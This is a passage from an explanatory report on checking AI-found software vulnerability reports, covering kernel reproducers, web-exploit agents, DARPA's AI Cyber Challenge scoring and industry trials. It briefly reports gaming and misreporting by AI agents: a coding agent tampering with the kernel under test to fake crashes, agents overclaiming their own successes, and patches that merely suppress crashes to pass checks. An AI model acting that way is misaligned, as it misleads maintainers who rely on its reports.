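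A failed run is harder to interpret. The report may be false, or the checker may have used the wrong version, settings or input. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, measured how often published proofs of concept fail when people try them. The 470,921 proof-of-concept reports they collected from 13 sources covered only 21% of the 234,982 flaws then in the CVE catalogue. The true share is probably higher, because more than 80% of the reports had no CVE identifier to match. Only 58% of the reports gave the steps for triggering the flaw, and 0.8% explained how to recognise success. Without that explanation, someone can run a test correctly and not know what the result means.

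Two groups of security researchers each tried to reproduce the same 150 published vulnerabilities, and settled any differences by trying again. Using only the published reports, they reproduced 42 (28%). They reproduced another 76 after combining several sources, drawing on their own expertise and getting help from language models, for a total of 118 (79%). At least 70% of the 108 initial failures therefore involved real flaws.

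Flaws were much easier to reproduce from proof-of-concept code than from manual steps. The researchers eventually reproduced 79 of the 83 flaws that came with code, at an average of three person-hours each, but only 39 of the 67 that came with manual steps, at 5.5 hours each. A maintainer with a new private report usually has no published sources to consult, although the reporter may be able to supply missing details.

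### ReproCue on the Linux kernel

Google's AI system Sashiko reviews proposed changes to the Linux kernel and emails developers warnings about suspected bugs. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents ReproCue, a tool for turning such warnings into reproducers. ReproCue uses records of 317 successful reproductions of older bugs, grouped by the part of the kernel they affected. One AI agent writes the test program, and another prepares the kernel and virtual machine needed to run it.

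Wu and colleagues tested ReproCue on the 100 most recent reviews in which Sashiko had flagged a problem. They counted a crash as a success only if it matched the failure described in the review, and two of them checked the crashes by hand. All three AI agents in the table used the DeepSeek-V4-Flash model.

| System | Crashes | Crashes matching the review | Average time per review | Average model fee per review |
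|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReproCue | 52 | 49 | 73 minutes | $0.21 |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent | 24 | 13 | 62 minutes | $0.22 |
| K-Repro, an earlier kernel reproduction agent | 13 | 10 | 120 minutes | $0.31 |
| SyzDirect, a fuzzer aimed at chosen code | 27 | 9 | 24 hours | none |

ReproCue's fees come to about $0.43 per matching reproducer, not counting the cost of computers or the researchers' time. With a different model, Qwen-3.8-Flash, ReproCue produced 42 matching reproducers at about ten times the fee per review. K-Repro's result is less certain because its code is not public, and Wu and colleagues had to rebuild it from the published description.

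A crash alone was poor evidence of the reported bug. Two-thirds of SyzDirect's crashes did not show the failure described in the review. ReproCue's three false confirmations came from similar faults it triggered elsewhere in the code. Eight of Claude Code's 24 crashes came from tampering with the kernel under test. A verification system therefore has to stop the agent from altering the program being tested.

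A real bug could also look false in the wrong test environment. Of the 100 reviews, 61 needed something other than the default environment. When Wu and colleagues stopped ReproCue from changing the environment, its matches fell from 49 to 11, so at least 38 bugs it could otherwise reproduce would have looked false.

ReproCue also missed many bugs that were certainly real. In a separate test on 100 older kernel bugs with known triggers, it reproduced 64, caused the wrong crash in four cases and no crash in the other 32. If it also reproduces 64% of the real bugs that Sashiko reports, its 49 matches imply that about 77 of the 100 reviews were right and that about 28 of the 51 failures concerned real bugs. This estimate is rough because the older bugs may have been easier or harder to reproduce, but it shows that a failed run is weak evidence that a report is wrong.

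### How kernel maintainers responded

Wu and colleagues sent their 49 matching reproducers to the mailing-list discussions of the affected changes. Maintainers replied to 35 and confirmed 34. They did not accept the other one because it crashed the kernel by brute force, so it had little practical use.

| Sender | Emails that received a reply | Emails that led to a confirmed bug | Confirmed share of those with a reply |
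|---|---|---|---|
| ReproCue's researchers | 71.4% | 69.4% | 97% |
| Sashiko | 21.2% | 9.3% | 44% |
| Syzbot, which reports crashes found by fuzzing | 19.5% | 16.4% | 84% |

The comparison can't show how much the reproducers helped. Wu and colleagues sent only reports they had already reproduced, so nearly all of them were true, whereas some of Sashiko's warnings were false. For that reason, Wu and colleagues describe this part of their work as observational.

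Syzbot's results suggest that the sender also affected whether maintainers replied. Its reports concern crashes that have happened, yet they received no more replies than Sashiko's written warnings. Maintainers may find it easier to ignore a machine's email than a researcher who joins their discussion. When maintainers did reply, they confirmed Syzbot's reports nearly twice as often as Sashiko's. Evidence from running the code may have made Syzbot's reports easier to accept, or more of them may have been true.

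An experiment could separate these explanations. The researchers could reproduce a set of bugs, then include the reproducer in a random half of their emails and send only the written description in the rest. Since all the bugs would be real, the experiment would waste little of the maintainers' time.

### AXE and Ulysses on web applications

Many web flaws don't cause a crash, so a verification system has to look for some other effect, such as access to a file that should be private. In *AXE*, Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a system that starts with a suspected type of weakness and its location in the source code, then tries to demonstrate the flaw on an isolated copy of the application. They used 40 critical vulnerabilities published in May and June 2024, and judged each attempt with automated tests that checked for effects such as a changed database record.

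AXE confirmed 12 of the 40 flaws (30%) with up to five tries. A single agent with the same information confirmed seven. Without the report details or the source code, AXE confirmed only four, the same number as each of two earlier tools that also lacked both. Most of the gain therefore came from knowing the flaws' locations. These locations were probably more accurate than those in an ordinary report, because Sajadi and colleagues had worked them out from patches, advisories and published exploits.

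All 40 flaws were real, so none of the 28 failures was evidence against a report. Sajadi and colleagues examined 25 of the failures and found that in 15 the system had misunderstood what the flaw allowed. In two of those 15, it declared the flaw not exploitable before it had finished exploring. A triager who trusted that conclusion would have closed a valid report. The researchers chose GPT-4o as the model partly because its training data ended before the flaws became public. A current model would probably confirm many more of them.

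When AXE succeeds, it also writes a report with instructions for reproducing the flaw. These instructions worked in a fresh environment for 11 of the 12 confirmed flaws. In the twelfth case, AXE's original attempt had worked, but AXE then added steps to the report that did not match that attempt. A report's instructions can therefore fail even when the system did demonstrate the flaw.

In a smaller test, Sajadi and colleagues gave AXE nine findings that a conventional scanner had produced for Letta, a platform for AI agents. The test averaged about eight minutes per finding, and AXE confirmed four of the nine. Three led to the same known vulnerability, and the fourth led to an unpublished one that Letta's developers had already removed from the latest version. The researchers found no way for an outsider to exploit the other five. AXE made no false confirmations, but with only five false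 findings in the test, its true rate of false confirmation could be as high as about 52%.

Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues (2026), in *ULYSSES*, were concerned with advisories that describe a flaw without demonstrating it. They estimate that about half of the 1,560 advisories GitHub reviewed in May 2026 lacked a working proof. They tested their system, Ulysses, on 25 recently published flaws in real web applications:

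- with the basic facts from the advisory, it demonstrated ten;
- with the findings of a conventional scanner, it demonstrated three;
- with no information about the flaw, it demonstrated four.

Eleven of the 25 flaws had no public proof of concept, and Ulysses produced one for four of them. Oke and colleagues ran each test once per flaw, so the difference between three and four could be due to chance. Having the advisory made a larger difference, which matches AXE's results.

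In Ulysses, a separate program on another machine, not the agent, decides whether the agent has succeeded. The program places secret values in the application and confirms a result only if the agent obtains the right value or causes the expected effect. A confirmed result shows that the agent got past the application's defences, but not which flaw it used. When Ulysses had an advisory, Oke and colleagues therefore also checked that the successful attempt matched the reported flaw, and they inspected and reran every proof by hand.

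Another of their tests shows why this separation matters. It used 339 artificial cases, 129 of them vulnerable. One scanner was right about 48% of the cases it flagged, and another about 54%. Agents then tried to demonstrate the flagged flaws and judged their own success. Only 42% of the successes claimed by one kind of agent were real, and 19% for a simpler kind, so the agents' verdicts were less reliable than the scanners' unchecked lists.

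These agents had run the applications, but they still based their verdicts on their own reasoning about the output. With the independent check, Oke and colleagues report 100% precision "by construction". That figure follows from counting only confirmed effects, so it is not a measured error rate.

### Scoring in the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a competition in which automated systems searched open-source software for flaws and tried to repair them. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. The organisers had planted most of the flaws, so they knew what there was to find. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability as "one which enables a harness-reachable crash". A machine can check whether a flaw meets that definition, but the definition doesn't cover whether the project's maintainers would consider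 the crash a security problem.

*ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its system, gives the formula for each challenge:

score = accuracy multiplier × (discovery + repair + report assessment + bundles)

*SoK*, a study of the competition by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), reports that an input that triggered a flaw earned up to 2 points, a patch up to 6, and a correct judgment of somebody else's report up to 1. A bundle linked the evidence for one flaw and could gain or lose 7 points. A single wrong link made the whole bundle count as wrong, because the organisers thought wrong links would waste the most developer time.

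The accuracy multiplier was lenient towards moderate error. A system lost almost nothing if 90% of its submissions were accurate, 6% of its score if half were, and 13% if 40% were. These figures fit the formula

multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the accurate share. At curl's confirmed rate of about 5% in 2025, this formula would remove 81% of the score. The penalty still changed the ranking in the final. Theori, a security company, had about 227 points before it and 210.7 after it, and fell from second place to third. Only 32% of its patches were accurate.

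The scoring greatly understated the burden that duplicates would create in a real inbox, because a correct duplicate did not reduce a system's accuracy. One system submitted more than 1,200 inputs for a single flaw and lost only 1.1 points to the accuracy penalty, though a maintainer would probably have preferred a few false reports to that many duplicates.

The competition also compared two ways of judging reports. The organisers sent out 13 reports, of which eight were valid and five were not. Two teams relied mainly on a model reading the reports, and judged ten and nine correctly. A system that called every report valid would have got eight right. Two other teams relied mainly on matching reports to crashes that their systems had produced. One, which also used a model's judgment as a fallback, endorsed seven reports, all of them valid. The other endorsed eight, but two of those were invalid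 reports that it had matched to unrelated crashes.

Thirteen reports are too few to determine which method is more accurate, but the methods did differ in practice. The teams that looked for matching crashes never declared a report invalid. When they found no crash, they gave no answer, which is reasonable but leaves a maintainer with the same doubtful reports.

One planted flaw crashed the program only on the second attempt. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some teams' systems tried it once and discarded valid proofs. Automated checks also accepted bad patches. Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Code and a minimal patching agent on the same flaws. Experts found that 38% of the Claude Code patches that passed every automated check were wrong, as were 46% of the other agent's. Some only suppressed the crash, and others changed what the program did.

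DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports a cost of about $152 per successful task, including computing. The tasks ranged from judging a report to finding and repairing a flaw, so the figure is not comparable with ReproCue's $0.43 in model fees.

### Known flaws and live inboxes

A benchmark that contains only real flaws can't measure how often a system confirms false reports. AXE's 40 flaws, Ulysses's 25 and ReproCue's 100 older bugs were all real.

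In an inbox like curl's in 2025, about 50 of every 1,000 reports would be real. A system that confirms 64% of real flaws, as ReproCue did with the older kernel bugs, would confirm 32 of them. The share of its confirmations that are right then depends on how it handles the 950 false reports:

- if it wrongly confirms 1% of them, it adds about 10 false confirmations, and 77% of all its confirmations are right;
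- if it wrongly confirms 5%, it adds about 48, and only 40% are right.

Both versions would get the same score on a benchmark of known flaws.

The chance that a report is real after a failed run also depends on the base rate. In this inbox, only 18 of the more than 900 unconfirmed reports would be real, or about 2%, and a busy project could reasonably leave most of them until last. By the earlier estimate, more than half of the failures among Sashiko's reviews concerned real bugs, so ignoring them would be a mistake, even though the system and its result would be the same.

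Known flaws are also easier to test than many of the claims maintainers receive. Wu and colleagues chose older bugs with confirmed triggers, and Oke and colleagues chose web flaws with one of eight effects their system could observe. For example, Ulysses doesn't cover attacks that only make a service unavailable. Maintainers also receive reports about functions that don't exist and reports about documented behaviour, which made up three of Mythos's five findings in curl. Running the program can't show that documented behaviour isn't a vulnerability.

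Running the checks would probably be affordable. At ReproCue's average, 1,000 reports would require about $210 in model fees and 1,200 hours of machine time, compared with 2,000 hours of human work at two hours per report. The fees and machine time would differ for other kinds of software, and a person would still have to examine the confirmed reports.

A better test would give a system every report a project received over some period, including the rejected ones, and compare its results with the maintainers' verdicts. curl's published archive contains suitable reports. The reports would have to be newer than the model's training data, which might otherwise include the verdicts.

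## Trials that checked findings before sending them to projects

In 2026 several companies checked AI-found flaws before reporting them to working open-source projects. These trials show what maintainers did with the findings they received, but not exactly how much the checking helped, because no comparison group received unchecked reports.

### The GitHub and Microsoft pilot

On 17 November GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, published the results of a trial with six projects. GitHub's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026) reports that the companies cut thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports. The projects were AutoGPT, a platform for AI agents; Caddy, a web server; Express, a Node.js web framework; FastMCP, which connects AI models to outside tools; ImageMagick, an image-processing program; and Netty, networking code for Java programs. All six had received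 money from GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund.

商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a trial by Microsoft and GitHub on open-source code. Microsoft's security model, MAI Cyber, scanned the code, and GitHub Security Lab, a group of vulnerability researchers, removed duplicate findings. Seven people from Microsoft's FORGE Lab then checked the remaining findings by hand, confirmed that each problem existed and worked out a fix. The maintainers received a private report with the suggested fix. FORGE Lab also looks for flaws in Windows and the Linux kernel, according to *3 lessons from frontier AI vulnerability research* (Kim, 2026).

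"Thousands" of raw findings must mean at least 2,000, so fewer than one in 20 reached a maintainer. The rest weren't necessarily false, since some were duplicates and the researchers may have dropped others as trivial. A count for each stage would show how often MAI Cyber was wrong and how many of its mistakes only a person caught.

The manual checks took about two days per project, or 12 days in all. If one researcher handled each project, the work came to just under an hour per report sent, including time spent on findings the researcher rejected. If all seven researchers worked the full 12 days, it came to nearly seven hours per report. Either workload would be easy for Microsoft but too much for a volunteer with three hours a week.

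An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour before work on a fix could start, and that the checked reports made the work much more efficient. At half an hour each, the six projects would have needed 1,000 hours to read 2,000 raw findings, compared with about 50 hours for the 99 reports. Most of the time saved therefore came from findings the companies never sent, even if better writing also made each report quicker to read.

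By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws and had shipped 14 of the fixes in official releases. 商傳媒 gives no count of accepted or rejected reports, so the other 44 could include reports that maintainers had rejected, had accepted but not yet fixed, or had not yet read. If every fix means an accepted report, maintainers accepted between 56% and 100% of the reports.

Some of the 55 may also have been ordinary bugs, like most of the OSS-Scanner findings that curl's maintainers fixed. The pilot's researchers read each finding closely, so they probably separated bugs from vulnerabilities better than OSS-Scanner did, but we can't confirm that from the number of fixes.

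### MDASH and its internal test

The pilot shared its name, Codename MDASH, with the vulnerability-finding system that Microsoft (2026) announced in May. Several of the system's builders came from Team Atlanta, which won DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge with ATLANTIS. At the time of the announcement, Microsoft's security engineers and a small number of customers were using the system.

In MDASH, some AI agents scan the code and list suspected flaws, and others debate whether each one is real. A validation stage then tries to confirm the flaws that remain. InfoQ (2026) reports that the system also generates proofs automatically, and that Microsoft considers the framework around the models more important than any single model.

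The debate stage should catch some of the errors that a single reader makes, because one agent may notice a check that makes the code safe after another has overlooked it. But agents that share a misconception can all agree on it, as Claude did in all 25 runs that reported a database flaw in an application with no database. This makes the validation stage more important, though even a working reproducer may show only a harmless crash.

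MDASH found all 21 planted flaws in an internal test and reported no false positives, according to the security company Threatcop. With only 21 reports, the long-run share of false reports on similar code could still be as high as about 16%.

Precision would probably also be lower on ordinary code, where real flaws are much rarer than in a program with 21 planted ones. Microsoft has published no false positive rate for MDASH in real use.

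Microsoft's other results mostly come from tests on known flaws, which don't measure false reports. MDASH scored 88.45% on CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 real vulnerabilities, and Threatcop reports that the score had risen to 96.55% less than three weeks later. MDASH also found 96% of the flaws Microsoft had already confirmed in one Windows component and 100% in another.

iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* reports that MDASH also found 16 new flaws in Windows, four of which Microsoft rated critical. Microsoft's engineers wrote Windows and decide what counts as a security flaw in it, so they could settle doubtful cases themselves. In the pilot, Microsoft's researchers had to judge other people's software, which is closer to what most outside reporters do.

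### Patch the Planet

The security company Trail of Bits has run a larger programme than the pilot. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (June 2026) explains how staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to search open-source projects. They combined it with fuzzing, searches for flaws similar to known ones, and differential testing, in which a tester gives several programs the same task and compares what they do.

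Differential testing worked particularly well on cryptographic software. It exposed a flaw in an encryption feature of a widely used Python library and several problems with X.509, the standard format for the certificates that identify websites. Trail of Bits planned to add the X.509 cases to x509-limbo, a shared collection of tests. If two programs disagree about whether a certificate is valid, at least one of them probably has a bug. Anyone can reproduce this evidence, but somebody still has to work out which program is wrong and whether an attacker could benefit.

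Trail of Bits argues that finding bugs has become the easy part. With Codex, work that used to take weeks or months takes hours. Most of the effort now goes into confirming a finding, rating its severity and writing a patch that a maintainer will accept.

Trail of Bits also keeps a public tally. It covers 70 codebases and 2,036 "potential bugs reported", in three groups:

- 1,357 "reported + confirmed";
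- 213 with a fix open for review;
- 466 with a fix that the project had merged.

The three numbers add up to exactly 2,036, so each report almost certainly belongs to just one group. The 1,357 are then the reports without an open or merged fix and, despite the label, must include any that nobody has confirmed yet. Dividing 1,357 by 2,036 gives two-thirds, but this is not the share of reports that maintainers confirmed.

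The 1,357 probably also include rejected reports. Trail of Bits says its total covers "all reports filed, including reports closed during triage", and a report that a maintainer closed as invalid is unlikely to have an open or merged fix. Counting the 1,357 as confirmed would also leave out the 466 merged fixes, which are the best evidence in the tally that maintainers agreed with a report.

Merged fixes make up 23% of the 1,357 reports, and merged and open fixes together make up 33%. Neither figure is a confirmation rate, because a maintainer can confirm a bug long before anyone writes a fix. To calculate that rate, Trail of Bits would have to separate the reports into confirmed, rejected and undecided.

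The total may also include some bugs more than once. Four entries describe PostgreSQL database traffic stopping a packet capture in Scapy, a program for building and inspecting network packets. Three are rated medium and one is rated high. They could be separate faults with similar symptoms, but if they are the same fault, the total includes it four times and its ratings are inconsistent.

### Firefox bugs with test cases

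Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had a good experience with AI-found bugs before either of these programmes was public. In March 2026, it wrote in *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* that Anthropic's reports, unlike the usual AI submissions, came with minimal test cases. These let Mozilla's security team reproduce each problem quickly, and its engineers began adding fixes within hours.

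Mozilla issued 22 CVEs as a result and rated 14 of the bugs high severity. Anthropic had also found 90 other bugs, for a total of 112. Carlini and colleagues described all 112 as real, and Mozilla counted only 20% of them as vulnerabilities. Both descriptions are accurate, but a project estimating how many security advisories to expect needs the 20% figure.

Mozilla was also unusually well placed to use the test cases because it employs browser engineers and has fuzzed Firefox for years. A test case would be less useful to a lone volunteer who has to set up the right environment first.

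### What each trial counts as success

The trials report different outcomes and start counting at different points.

| Trial | Who checked before sending | What the project received | Published outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub and Microsoft | GitHub Security Lab and seven Microsoft researchers | Private report with a suggested fix | 55 of 99 fixed, 14 of them released |
| Patch the Planet | Trail of Bits | Report, in many cases with a patch | 466 of 2,036 with a merged fix |
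| Anthropic and Mozilla | Anthropic | Report with a minimal test case | 22 CVEs among 112 bugs |

The pilot's 56% can't fairly be compared with Patch the Planet's 23%, because the pilot counted only findings that had survived every check, while Trail of Bits included reports closed during triage. The pilot's 55 fixes were less than 3% of GitHub and Microsoft's raw findings. The six projects had also joined the trial and received funding, so their maintainers were probably more willing and able to respond than most.

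The pilot's result is also well above that of Anthropic's programme, where maintainers had patched 12% of reports by November, even though outside firms had checked more than a third of them. Anthropic sent about 50 times as many reports, and many went to projects that had not asked for them. The difference may be due more to the number of reports and the choice of projects than to the quality of the checks.

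The senders did most of the work of checking in all three trials. Microsoft and GitHub used their own staff, Trail of Bits used its engineers, and Anthropic prepared the test cases for Mozilla. This is fairer than the usual arrangement, because whoever runs the scanner decides how many findings there will be. If the sender also has to check them, it has a reason to run a more accurate scanner or stop sooner.

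Companies could probably afford to check many more findings before sending them to projects. *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide from the Linux Foundation's Alpha-Omega project, forecasts about 100,000 new CVE records in 2026. Checking that many reports at the pilot's rate of one to seven hours each would take about 50 to 350 full-time workers. This estimate is rough because many CVE records concern commercial software and the pilot's researchers were specialists, but the cost would be small for an industry that depends on open-source code.

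### From triage to patch review

Maintainers still have to act on accurate reports. A Netty maintainer who took part in the pilot said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck, and that repairs depended entirely on the maintainers' limited time. Casey John Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, said in a podcast quoted by the security company ReversingLabs that the biggest difficulty was getting maintainers to triage and test the proposed fixes.

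An invented example shows how checking can make each fix cheaper but increase the total work. Suppose a project receives 100 findings, of which 15 are real. A maintainer needs 45 minutes to read each one and four hours to write, test and release each fix:

- without checking by the sender, the project spends 75 hours reading and 60 hours fixing, or 135 hours for 15 fixes;
- if the sender removes the 85 false findings, the total falls to about 71 hours;
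- if the sender uses the time it has saved to find 60 real flaws, and attaches patches that take only two hours each to review and release, the total rises to 165 hours.

In the last case, each fix takes 2.75 hours instead of nine, but users get four times as many fixes, so the maintainer works longer in total than before anyone checked the findings. Better reports also increased the workload at curl in the spring of 2026.

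A patch from the sender saves time only if it is nearly right. *The Maintainer's Dilemma*, an essay by someone who maintains several small programs, describes how Jules, Google's coding agent, ran unattended on two of them while the writer was away. Jules submitted more than 120 pull requests, repeating about five different changes. It had found real problems, but none of its solutions was quite right.

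Nobody had checked those pull requests before submitting them, and the writer had started Jules, so they don't fairly represent what Trail of Bits sends. They do show that a report can identify a real bug and still come with a bad patch. In the study of the AI Cyber Challenge, many patches passed every automated check and were still wrong. A maintainer who trusts the sender too much may merge such a patch and believe the flaw is fixed.

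The person who checked the finding can often check the patch as well. They have already reproduced the failure, so they can confirm that the patch stops it and add a test that will catch it if it returns. But they usually lack the maintainer's knowledge of the project's design and of the unusual ways people use it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, argues that AI can help write and test fixes as well as find flaws, but expects that people will still have to verify the results for some time.

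There is another delay after a maintainer accepts a patch. In the pilot, 41 of the 55 fixes had not reached an official release by 15 November. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which supports open-source software for running online services, warned in April that the coming volume of patches would strain the systems for releasing and installing updates, and was recruiting volunteers to help (CNCF, 2026). Senders can't shorten this delay much by checking their findings first, because only the project can issue a release and users have to install it themselves.

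The wait can also be dangerous if the fix is already public, because attackers can read it before the maintainers have reviewed it. This would apply to the 213 open fixes in Trail of Bits' tally if they are public. A sender can limit this risk by attaching the patch to a private report, as long as the project has someone free to review it.
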